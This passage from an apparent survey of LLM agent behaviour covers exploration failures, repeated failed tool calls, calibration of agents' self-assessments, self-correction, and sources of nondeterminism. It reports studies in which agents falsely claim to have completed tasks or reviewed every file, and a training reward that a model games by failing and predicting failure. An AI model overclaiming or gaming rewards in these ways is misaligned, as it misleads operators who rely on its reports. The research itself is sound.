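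The 27-billion-parameter model explored more when the options were numbered instead of shown as coloured buttons, trying almost 90% of the ten options. The payoffs worked the same way in both versions, so greediness seems to depend more on the prompt than on a judgement that exploring isn't worth it.

The smallest model also had a cruder fault, frequency bias, a tendency to choose whatever action appears most often in the history. The researchers generated random histories and repeated the last action up to 100 times. The 2-billion-parameter model picked the most frequent action in 96% of cases, even when another had earned a higher reward. The 27-billion-parameter model did so in only 14%, but was greedy instead. Schmied and colleagues suspect that frequency bias comes from pretraining, since a model that learns to predict text learns to continue patterns. *Game-TARS* reports a similar problem,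 in which its model learned mainly to repeat the previous key press.

### Training, or a few lines of code

Schmied and colleagues then fine-tuned the smaller models with reinforcement learning, using the clipped objective described earlier. The reward was the button's payoff, with a penalty of 5 for any output that contained no valid action. After 30,000 updates, the share of the ten buttons that the 2-billion-parameter model tried had risen by 12 percentage points. Its frequency bias also weakened when the history contained at most ten repetitions, with the share of choices going to the most frequent action falling from 70% to 35%. The bias stayed strong after many repetitions. Adding 1 to the reward whenever the model tried a new button raised the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70%, so it helps to reward the missing behaviour directly.

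Training also helped in tic-tac-toe, where each action changes the situation. With a win counted as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, the 2-billion-parameter model's average return rose from 0.15 to 0.75 against an opponent that moved at random. An agent would score 0.75 if, for example, it won 80% of its games, drew 15% and lost 5%. Against a strong search program, the average return rose from −0.95 to 0, the same as drawing every game.

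These results depended on a list of legal moves in the prompt. Without it, the fine-tuned model reached only 0.45 against the random opponent. It had a picture of the board but apparently had trouble working out which squares were free. A line of code can fill this gap in knowledge, and AutoHarness shows that a model can write such code itself.

In the button game, the simplest remedy worked best. Making the agent try every button once at the start improved performance more than any other exploration method the researchers tested, and Gemma 2 27B nearly matched UCB. Once the agent had some evidence about each button, it chose well. It had earned too little before because it hadn't explored enough to learn about the buttons. It couldn't have learned from pretraining which button would give the highest reward in a new game.

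Even the wording of the goal can matter. In *Exploration with Foundation Models*, Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025) gave older models a similar problem with two versions of the prompt. In the first, the goal was to earn the most by pulling the arm most likely to succeed. In the second, it was to earn the most by finding out which arm that was. The models explored much better with the second version. GPT-4 did best with it but still struggled when the best arm was only slightly better than the next.

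A harness can go further and take the final choice away from the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the knowing-doing gap as a model being able to write the right algorithm but not carry it out, and recommends having an interpreter run the code. Gemma could write UCB, so a harness could have executed it. This fully solves the problem for bandits, but few tasks people give to agents have a known algorithm or a short list of options. Trying every option once works with ten buttons but would be a bad way to choose a flight or delete files.

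### Repeating a call that has just failed

Agents that call software tools often get stuck repeating a call that has already failed. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, studied six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters and found a cause other than failure to understand the error message. The models worked in a simulated office with twelve tools for things like files, contacts and calendars. For each test, Gumaan took a correct call and introduced a typical mistake, such as a missing argument or a badly formatted date. Gumaan then measured the probability the model assigned to the faulty call before the attempt, and again after the harness had added the call and its error message to the history.

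Recording the failure made the models more likely to repeat it. Among four candidates (the failed call, the correct one and two other wrong ones), the failed call's average share of the probability rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Across models, its share after the failure ranged from 0.25 for Llama-3.2-1B to 0.88 for the smallest model. If each model had always taken its most likely token, it would have written the exact failed call in 19% of cases, compared with none before the failure.

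To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that didn't indicate whether the call had worked. Let C be the history before the attempt, a the failed call, e the error message and n the neutral one. The change in the log-probability of writing a again splits into two parts:

log P(a | C, a, e) − log P(a | C) = [log P(a | C, a, n) − log P(a | C)] + [log P(a | C, a, e) − log P(a | C, a, n)]

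The first bracket is the effect of having the call's text in the history, and the second is the effect of learning that it failed. The text accounted for 83% of the increase. Error messages had little influence in either direction, and a longer message that named the correct argument made no clear difference. In a second set of tests, on program repair, Python's error messages made the models slightly less likely to repeat the faulty code, but having that code in the history had a much larger effect in the opposite direction. The models had at least some of the information they needed, but their tendency to copy earlier text outweighed it.

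If the text is the problem, the harness should be able to help by changing the history. Gumaan let Qwen2.5-0.5B work freely on 24 office tasks with several versions of the harness:

| After a failed call, the harness… | Failed actions that exactly repeat an earlier failure | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the call and the error message | 31% | 42% |
| Also has an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 58% |
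| Deletes both | 80% | 33% |
| Replaces the call with a short description of the failure | 16% | 33% |
| Keeps both but blocks the same text in the model's output | 8% | 42% |
| Uses the description and the block together | 7% | 33% |

Deleting the failure from the history led to by far the most repetition. The harness always took the most likely token, so the agent made the same mistake again when its old history was restored. With random sampling, the retry could have differed.

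However, less repetition didn't lead to more success. In one run with the block, the model reused the same faulty call with pieces of the error message added as an extra argument. About 18% of this model's actions were ordinary prose where the harness needed a tool call, and no change to the history would fix that. The instruction not to repeat calls raised success, though its effect on repetition was too small to distinguish from chance. Gumaan offers no explanation for this. The study used 24 tasks and one very small model, so I would not rely much on this result.

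### Finding another way

To recover from a failed action, an agent has to avoid repeating it and find one that works. Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Hell or High Water*, tested this with 830 questions about databases and a library of 4,450 functions. Each question has at least two solutions that use different functions. In the hard version, the harness disables the first relevant function the agent calls, and the agent receives a message telling it to try another. The question remains solvable, so a perfect agent's accuracy would not fall.

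| Model | Accuracy, all functions working | Accuracy, first choice disabled | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4% | 41.1% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 38.4% | 37% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 38.9% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.3% | 23.3% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 64.1% | 35.3% | 45% |

Most of these large losses don't come from a knowing-doing gap. The agents had to search the library by writing queries, and in 53% to 66% of failures the right function never appeared in the results. In another 12% to 26%, it appeared but the agent never used it, which is closer to a failure to use available information. When Wang and colleagues put just the three functions needed into the prompt, Qwen2.5 lost only a little accuracy after one of them failed. It could follow a second route it had been shown, but finding one among thousands of functions was much harder.

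Larger models in the same family were generally more accurate, but they did not lose a smaller share of their accuracy when a function failed. A better search tool might therefore help more than a moderately larger model, although the experiment didn't test that. It also left out reasoning models, partly because of their cost.

A good agent should stop when there is no other way to do the task. When the library contained only useless functions, Llama 3.3 often gave up early, while Qwen2.5 usually kept going until it ran out of turns. Persistence can be useful, but each extra step uses more compute.

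### Seeing, choosing and timing in Atari games

An agent that works from images may also choose badly because it misreads the screen, even if its choice makes sense given what it thinks is there. In a September 2025 study, Sasso and colleagues had GPT-4o play seven Atari games known for rare rewards. The model received four recent frames and a list of actions, with no explanation of the game. The table compares its scores with those of people and of Rainbow, a reinforcement learning agent that learns each game from scratch.

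| Game | GPT-4o | Rainbow, 250,000 steps | Rainbow, 25 million steps | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 21 | 8 | 32 | 29.6 |
| Gravitar | 500 | 64 | 2,405 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0 | 544 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall | −158 | −26 | −7 | 6,464 |
| Private Eye | −1,000 | 503 | 1,573 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 600 | 681 | 2,093 | 12,326 |
| Venture | 0 | 8 | 1,513 | 1,188 |

GPT-4o did well in games where a simple strategy was enough. In Freeway, it recognized its character and moved it up across the road. In Gravitar, it found its ship and fired at an enemy. In Venture, it failed to find its own character, a small pink square, which is an error of perception that better decision-making wouldn't have fixed. In Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, it correctly described what to do, such as fetching a key or jumping over a pit, but got the timing and momentum wrong.

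Sasso and colleagues classify all these failures as examples of the knowing-doing gap, which seems too broad. Gemma had calculated which button to press and could press any of them. GPT-4o knew that it should jump over the pit, but nothing shows that it knew at which frame to press the button. Liu and colleagues say that text leaves out this kind of detail about movement. So these two games are better evidence for training on interaction than for a failure to use knowledge.

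We can't tell from the study how many points the agent lost to each kind of error because, unlike in the BUTLER experiments, the agent never received a true list of the objects on screen. Sasso and colleagues do cite *TextAtari*, a 2025 benchmark that describes Atari screens in words, where language models reasoned and planned much better over long games.

They also combined the two kinds of agent in Freeway. A reinforcement learning agent practised the game while GPT-4o occasionally took over for a while. Over 100,000 steps, the pair learned much faster than the reinforcement learning agent alone. The researchers chose Freeway because GPT-4o already had the right strategy and the controls are simple, so the result is close to a best case.

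### What newer models do

Much of this evidence comes from small or old models. The most informative test of 2026 models is *STOCKTAKE* (2026), in which Deb and Krishnan had four of them manage an electronics importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks. Hidden problems, such as a congested port or a failing supplier, show up only in noisy weekly figures. Each week, the model places an order and writes a diagnosis of the situation, so Deb and Krishnan can score the two separately.

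The skill score compares the agent's total cost with the costs of two programs. One follows a simple ordering rule and ignores all the warning signs. The other, the reference, receives the same weekly figures as the model, calculates the probability of each hidden problem and simulates about 200 possible futures before it orders:

skill = (cost of simple rule − cost of agent) / (cost of simple rule − cost of reference)

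In one episode, the simple rule cost $9,101, the reference $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539, for a skill of 562/2,169 ≈ 0.26.

| Model | Hidden problems detected | Average skill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 |

All four detected the problems about equally well, usually in the week they began. Two of them still did worse than a rule that ignores every warning. In the episode above, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly diagnosed a blocked port but counted 104 units in transit as available stock, although many were stuck behind that port. It stopped ordering and ended with four weeks of empty shelves. DeepSeek-V4-Pro made the opposite mistake in another episode. It responded to a two-week canal closure by using air freight, locking in shipping rates for four weeks and ordering 80 more units, when customers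 were buying about 20 a week.

Deb and Krishnan also report that, in long disruptions, stock ran out in 34% to 43% of the weeks when the models diagnosed the problem correctly. They warn that this doesn't simply show a failure to act. Stock ran out less often in weeks when the models missed a problem, because severe problems are easier to notice and also more likely to exhaust stock.

This is a looser knowing-doing gap than Gemma's. A manager who knows that the port is blocked still has to work out how many units to order. The reference program also had the simulation's exact probabilities, while the models had only a description in words. The models therefore fell short partly because they never did the necessary calculations. A planner in the harness could do them, much as Bo An proposes.

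A narrower test of whether models follow their own conclusions gives much smaller numbers. In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), leading models made decisions about cancer treatment. In 3.1% to 9.1% of cases, a model's reasoning mentioned the correct next step but its final decision left it out. Sometimes the model asked for more information instead, which may be reasonable in medicine. These were single decisions, so they don't show what happens over fifty steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the smallest gap, but it also committed to an answer more readily, and that answer was often wrong.

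Reasoning before acting appears to narrow the gap. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b find a key and unlock a door in a maze written as text. They estimated what the model believed from its internal activations and what it preferred from its choices, and calculated how much value it lost by not taking the action that best fitted both. The average loss was 0.467 when the model had to act at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned. These are rough estimates, since the inferred preferences predicted only 45% of the model's choices in new states, even after it had reasoned. The fault is clearer in three examples where the model correctly reported a wall in the direction it had chosen and walked into it.

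Some larger models also explore too little. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and a DeepSeek model usually settled on the better of two options but rarely switched after a loss. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents had 50 rounds to delegate work to one of two other agents. They committed to one within the first few rounds, often the worse one, and never reconsidered. The block-building agents, which ran on newer models, had a similar weakness. However, GPT-5.2-High earned a perfect score on the bandit game in the AutoHarness tests.

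Recovery from obvious errors has improved more clearly. In *AgentFaultBench*, Gupta (2026) injected tool failures while agents worked in GitLab, a service for managing code. Advice on how to recover helped GPT-4o mini, but Claude and OpenAI's Sol already completed the recoverable cases without it. Agents still have trouble with less obvious errors. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) found that agents treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of trials, but a plausible wrong value in only 58.8%. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong. Reasoning models changed their plans more often than similar models without reasoning, but recovered no more often. An agent that doesn't notice a false value lacks knowledge that the harness can supply by checking the value against another source.

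The numbers from the small models shouldn't be applied to the leading models of late 2026. None of these newer studies repeats the ten-button test or Gumaan's experiment on such a model, and both frequency bias and the copying of failed calls were already weaker in the larger of the small models. The tendency to settle too early has appeared in much stronger models, so a harness that makes an agent compare alternatives is still worthwhile when trying them takes little effort.

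## Can agents tell whether they have succeeded?

An agent that works alone has to judge its own progress to decide when to stop, retry or ask a person for help. Its operator relies on the same judgement when accepting work that nobody else checks. Kraishan's agents often missed plausible but wrong values, and such errors can easily end up in work that an agent reports as finished. Better self-evaluation would also make agents more capable, since they could pick out the successful attempt among several.

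An agent that asks for help also has to work out why it is unsure. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, points out that the action may be difficult or the request may be vague, such as an order for a shirt with no size or colour. Only a vague request is a reason to question the user. Matsnev had agents report their confidence in the action and their doubt about the request as separate numbers at each step, and ask a question whenever the doubt passed a threshold. The tests included a version of ALFWorld in which half the tasks lacked a necessary detail. Averaged over five models, the F1 score, which penalizes both missed and needless questions, was 73% higher than with a single confidence number.

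### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the actual success rate. Discrimination is the ability to give successes higher confidence than failures. An agent can have either one without the other.

Let cᵢ be the confidence, from 0 to 1, that an agent states in attempt i, and let yᵢ be 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. Researchers mostly use these measures:

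- Expected calibration error sorts the n attempts into bins by confidence, for example 0 to 10% and 10 to 20%. It equals Σ_b (n_b/n) · |acc_b − conf_b|, where n_b is the number of attempts in bin b, acc_b is their success rate and conf_b is their average confidence. Zero is perfect.
- The Brier score is the average squared error, (1/n) Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)². Lower is better, and the score depends on both calibration and discrimination.
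- AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as half. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

Suppose three agents attempt the same ten tasks, and each succeeds on the same four:

| | Confidence in the 4 successes | Confidence in the 6 failures | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
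| Agent A | 40% each | 40% each | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Agent B | 95% each | 85% each | 0.53 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Agent C | 60%, 60%, 60%, 20% | 60%, 60%, 20%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

Agent A is perfectly calibrated, since it reports 40% confidence and succeeds 40% of the time, but its confidence doesn't help an operator choose which four results to accept. Agent B is badly overconfident, yet an operator who accepted only results above 90% would make no mistakes. Agent C is calibrated and somewhat informative. Its four successes and six failures form 4 × 6 = 24 success–failure pairs. Counting each tie as half, each success at 60% scores 5, because it has higher confidence than four failures and ties with two. The success at 20% scores 2, because it ties with four failures and has lower confidence than two. The AUROC is therefore (3 × 5 + 2)/24 ≈ 0.71.

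Agent B's fault is much easier to repair, because software can learn from past results that 95% means success and 85% means failure. Adjusting Agent A's numbers can't add information they don't contain.

This also happens with real agents. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B play ALFWorld and state at each step its chance of eventually succeeding. These forecasts had an AUROC of 0.293, so the model tended to be more confident in the games it lost. Standard recalibration cut the calibration error from 0.650 to less than 0.001, but only by making the forecasts nearly identical, and the AUROC became 0.498. On calibration error alone, this useless forecast would rank best of the four that Lin and colleagues compared.

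### Predicting success on 100 software tasks

The most detailed test of self-evaluation in coding agents dates from February 2026. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, where a typical solution changes about 107 lines in four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted them. A separate agent running on the same model then estimated the probability of success at several points:

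- Before the work, it had the task description and could read the code.
- During the work, it received the record so far, after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps.
- After the work, it received the finished patch, with the changes already in place. In one version, it reviewed the patch for correctness. In another, its instructions were to look for bugs first.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
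|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Predicted at 75% of the steps | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Predicted after ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Predicted after a search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC at 75% of the steps | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| AUROC after ordinary review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
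| AUROC after a search for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

After an ordinary review, all three models predicted at least twice as many successes as there were. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks put the chance of success at 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for solved tasks put it below 30%. The agents therefore overestimated their chances far more often than they underestimated them.

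For all three models, AUROC was slightly lower after the work than before it, even though the finished patch was then available to judge. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work, the agent gave a 45% chance of success because it might not find the exact name of an internal setting. The finished patch looked sensible and the estimate rose to 82%, but the patch failed. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws attention away from what makes the task hard.

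However, the evidence for this is weak, because there were only 100 tasks and as few as 22 successes. The 95% confidence interval for Claude's AUROC runs from 0.49 to 0.78 before the work and from 0.42 to 0.67 after it. The intervals overlap so much that the order could be due to chance, and both include 0.5, so Claude may have been unable to tell successes from failures at either point. But the overconfidence is far too large to be due to chance.

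Confidence fell during the work in 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's, a pattern that Kaddour and colleagues call "cold feet". The drop is little help to a harness in deciding which runs to stop early, because average confidence in successful and failed runs stayed within five points throughout, and Claude's fell slightly more in the runs that succeeded. Gemini is a partial exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 by the halfway point. Claude's average estimate was 17% three quarters of the way through, then 61% when a reviewer received the finished patch. Its confidence seems to have depended more on what it was shown than on whether the work was right.

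Favoring their own work doesn't explain the models' overconfidence. In a smaller comparison with 25 tasks, GPT and Gemini both rated GPT's patches higher than Gemini's, by 23 and 19 points respectively.

The estimating agents could read files but not run code, because running the tests might have revealed the answer. The study therefore measures how well models judge software by reading it, which limits how far the results apply to coding agents in practice. A programmer who could only read the code would also miss bugs.

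### Asking for bugs

Telling the models to look for bugs lowered every model's average estimate of success by 12 to 15 points. It also improved calibration, with the error falling from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. In one task, a patch that failed had added a field to a list of data to fetch from a book catalogue. The estimated chance of success was 85% in an ordinary review but 25% in the bug search, which found that another function would still leave the field out of the results.

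But an agent that succeeds 35% of the time and estimates 73% on average would become better calibrated if it subtracted any moderate number from every estimate. To find out whether the bug search did more than this, Kaddour and colleagues compared how far the estimates fell for working and failed patches. GPT's estimates fell by 11 points for working patches and 12 for failed ones, a nearly uniform shift that leaves the ranking of patches unchanged.

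A simple formula can achieve the same thing without another review. Platt scaling replaces the stated confidence s with

p = 1/(1 + e^−(αs + β)),

choosing α and β to fit results that are already known. As long as α is positive, the order of the estimates stays the same, so AUROC doesn't change. Applied to GPT's ordinary reviews, this gave a calibration error of 0.01, far better than the 0.30 from the bug search. With an AUROC of only 0.58 to work with, the corrected estimates presumably all lay near 35%, much like Agent A's 40%.

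Gemini and Claude may have gained more. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points on failed patches and 5 on working ones, and Claude's by 16 and 8. A larger fall on failed patches is what we would expect if the search found real bugs, but neither difference is statistically significant. The search raises the cost per patch from $0.23 to $0.52, but it is probably still worth trying where a bad patch is expensive.

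A second opinion from another company's model gives limited reassurance. Before work began, all three models made the same prediction about whether a task would succeed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. When the models searched for bugs, they agreed in 44% of cases, and 38% of those shared judgments were correct.

Newer models can be overconfident too. Lin and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro 300 questions that required several searches. It answered 72% correctly, but its stated chance of success was too high at every step.

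### Search tools and code tools

The agent's tools can also change its confidence. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-3B without tools, when prompted to use a tool, and after reinforcement learning with the tool. The tool was a search engine for factual questions and a Python interpreter for mathematics. The table gives the model's average confidence in its answers to questions it got wrong in all three conditions.

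| Questions | Tool | No tool | Prompted to use it | Trained to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| HotpotQA | Search | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| AIME 2024 | Python | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| AIME 2025 | Python | 97% | 90% | 88% |
| MATH-500 | Python | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Using a search engine made the model more confident in its mistakes, while using Python made it less confident in them. Xuan and colleagues attribute this difference to the feedback from each tool. A faulty program often stops with an error message, but a search engine nearly always returns something, and text that shares words with the question can look like support for a wrong answer.

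The explanation is plausible, but the experiment changed the type of question along with the tool, so confidence might have differed between factual questions and mathematics anyway. The model is also very small. Python's benefit is modest in absolute terms, since 87% confidence is still far too high for answers that are all wrong.

### Training agents to predict failure

All these estimates came from models that nobody had trained for this purpose in the experiments, apart from whatever their developers had done. Supporters of fine-tuning can reply that self-evaluation is a skill like any other. A suitable reward is 1 − (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the true chance of success is p, the average reward is

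1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²,

which is highest when c = p. The agent earns the most by stating its real chances.

This reward can go wrong when training also rewards success. Xuan and colleagues tried the sum y − (c − y)². Under this rule, an answer given with zero confidence earns 0 whether it is right or wrong, so a model can avoid any penalty by failing and saying that it will fail. On Natural Questions, calibration error fell from 0.528 to 0.091, but accuracy also fell, from 43.1% to 22.3%. Xuan and colleagues then changed the reward so that every correct answer earned at least 1 and every wrong one at most 0. With this change, accuracy was 45.5%, but calibration error was still high at 0.303.

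*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, October 2026) applied the idea to tasks with many steps. At each step, the agent states its confidence that the whole attempt will succeed. When the attempt ends, the software scores each statement against the result. GRPO already has the agent try each task several times, so getting these results requires no extra attempts.

Hathidara first trained Qwen2.5-7B on recorded attempts in three environments. AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.68 in ALFWorld, from 0.58 to 0.72 in the text game TextWorld, and from 0.46 to 0.85 in WebShop. A rule that used only step number and output length scored 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80. This works because failed attempts tend to run until the step limit, so late steps mostly belong to failures. After Hathidara removed the influence of step number and length, the trained model still scored between 0.63 and 0.81, while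 the untrained one was close to chance. Training had therefore added information beyond step number and length, though less than it first appeared.

In a separate experiment, the agent trained while playing ALFWorld. Across four versions of the reward, calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Only about 6% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, and Hathidara acknowledges that much of the improvement came from the agent learning how rarely it succeeds.

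The agent also learned which tasks were hard, which is different from learning which attempts would fail. Suppose an agent attempts each of two tasks six times, solving one five times and the other once. If it always states an 83% chance of success on the easier task and 17% on the harder one, it is almost perfectly calibrated and its AUROC is 30/36 ≈ 0.83. But its estimates don't distinguish the failed attempt at the easier task from the five successful ones.

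Hathidara measured this directly by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task. During the first three steps, AUROC was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 after it, and none of the rewards changed it significantly. On TextWorld, however, AUROC improved by 0.07 over the first three steps, but the gain disappeared over the full episode.

What the agent learned is still useful to an operator deciding which tasks to give to a person. Among the 10% of early steps in which the agent was most confident, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%, while the agent solved only about 20% of tasks overall. It would help much less in choosing the best of five attempts, because the agent didn't get better at comparing them. The method also hasn't been tested on a leading model, which might already be better at judging its own attempts.

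### Correcting mistakes without feedback

Before agents became common, researchers argued over whether language models could judge their own answers. In *Self-Refine* (2023), a language model writes an answer, criticizes it and revises it, with no further training. This can work only if the model is better at finding mistakes than at avoiding them.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that some of the reported gains from self-correction depended on outside help. In experiments including those of *Reflexion*, the software used the correct answer to decide when to stop revising, so the model could never spoil an answer that was already right. With this help, GPT-3.5's accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. When it had to decide for itself, its accuracy fell from 75.9% to 74.7% after two rounds, and GPT-4's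 fell from 95.5% to 89.0%. Generating extra answers can also help without any criticism. A majority vote among nine GPT-3.5 answers reached 88.2%, compared with 83.0% for nine answers exchanged in a debate.

The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) concluded that no earlier work had shown models correcting their own mistakes on general tasks through prompted self-criticism alone, but that correction worked well with reliable outside feedback. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reported gains both with and without outside information, though results were steadier with it.

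Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (June 2026) showed in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* that how much a model gains from reviewing its own answer depends heavily on the task. They tested five newer models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. The largest gains came on satisfiability problems, in which the model must find true or false values that make a logical formula true. Solutions to these problems are hard to find but easy to check. A second pass removed about two thirds of the errors on average and turned a correct answer into a wrong one in at most 2.1% of cases. On sets of harder reasoning and knowledge questions, the rate of correct answers turned wrong reached 13%. In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue on about 99% of turns and scored worse.

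The title of Huang and colleagues' paper is too sweeping for newer models, but their explanation holds up well. Revision helps when the model can check its answer. However, Stav and colleagues only compared two passes with one, and didn't test whether a vote among several answers would have done as well with the same compute. Most software repairs, unlike logical formulas, also can't be checked just by reading them.

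### Checks from outside

Running a patch's tests can be a much more reliable way for an agent to tell whether it has succeeded than reviewing the patch again, because the tests give it new information. *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026) found that agents reported far more successes than manual checks confirmed. In the simulated robot tasks of *From Language to Action* (2026), every model that failed reported some of its failures as successes.

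A separate model acting as judge can't replace such evidence. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied 9,876 customer-service conversations from a successor to τ-bench. In 45% of failures on the airline tasks and 48% on the retail tasks, the agent ended by claiming to have done something that the database didn't show. Five language models were tested as judges with several prompts, and none exceeded an AUROC of 0.65 at telling these false claims from real successes. Even giving them a full description of the correct outcome barely helped. The judges tended to accept a confident closing message as proof of success.

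A simple statistical classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.83 on new tasks. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of conversations, it caught 72% of the false claims, compared with 13% for the best judge. However, half of its flags were false alarms, and it did much worse when trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or vice versa. In the telephone-support tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, false claims made up only 3% of failures. The customer's check may explain the low rate, but no other set of tasks had one, so the cause could be something else about telephone support.

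Sometimes the agent already has the evidence and still gives a false report. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to review collections of files. In 68% of runs, the agent left at least one file unread, even though a file counted as read if the agent had seen a single distinctive line of it. In 53% of these incomplete reviews, the agent claimed to have covered everything, and in another 27% it didn't mention the gap. The team made the collections demanding, partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce this behaviour, so the rates would be lower in easier work.

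Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. These agents only had to report which files they had opened, and they had a record of that, so their task was easier than predicting whether a patch will pass hidden tests. Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards reports that look complete, though they didn't test this. They determined which files each agent had read by checking its tool calls, without using a model, so a harness could make the same comparison before it passes a report to the user.

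## Why the same agent acts differently on the same task

The same agent may act differently from one run to the next even if nobody has changed the task, the model or the software. Some of this variation is deliberate, because many harnesses choose tokens at random. The rest comes from rounding, other people's use of the same server and changes in the environment, so it persists when an operator turns off the random choice.

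### Sampling

A language model gives each possible next token a score zᵢ. The software converts the scores into probabilities,

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T),

and draws a token. T is the temperature. If "cabinet" has a probability of 0.6 and "countertop" 0.4 at T = 1, the probabilities become 0.69 and 0.31 at T = 0.5, and 0.55 and 0.45 at T = 2. As T approaches 0, the likelier token gets all the probability, so at "temperature 0" the software simply takes the token with the highest score.

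Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Order*, measured how temperature affects the consistency of agents that place medical orders in a test environment built from real, de-identified patient records. They ran each of 50 tasks five times. On the tasks where Llama-3.1-8B ordered anything, two runs of the same task produced different sets of orders 33% of the time at a temperature of 0.05 and 78% of the time at 0.7. For Qwen3-4B, the figure rose from 8% to 29%.

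A random number generator started from the same seed repeats its draws, so sampling alone doesn't make a run unrepeatable. Runs at temperature 0 often differ, although in theory they should be identical even without a seed.

### Rounding

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition. BF16, a 16-bit format widely used for language models, keeps eight significant binary digits, so the next number it can store after 1 is about 1.0078. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1:

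- (0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 = 0.0043 + 1, which rounds up to 1.0078 because 0.0043 is more than half the gap.
- (0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 becomes 1 + 0.0027, because 1.0016 rounds down to 1. The second sum then rounds down to 1 as well.

With 32-bit numbers (FP32), both orders give the same sum.

Such differences rarely affect the output, since the most likely token usually leads by a wide margin. They matter when two tokens are almost tied. In one case from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one computer setup. On another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. At temperature 0, the model therefore produced "know" on the first setup and "have" on the second.

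One study tested models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. In BF16, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across these combinations, or about three of the 30 problems. In FP32, the standard deviation was zero.

### Other people's requests

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed that multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor gave exactly the same bits every time. The order of addition can still change on a single machine, but the paper showed that the common explanation, that the processor's many cores finish in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong.

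The main cause is the batch size. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch whose size varies with demand, and the software divides up the arithmetic in whatever way is fastest for that size. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) gives the example of a request that needs the sum of a, b, c and d. If the request is alone, two cores share the work and compute (a + b) + (c + d). If three other requests arrive with it, there is enough work to give each core whole requests, so one core computes ((a + b) + c) + d, which rounds differently even though the prompt is the same.

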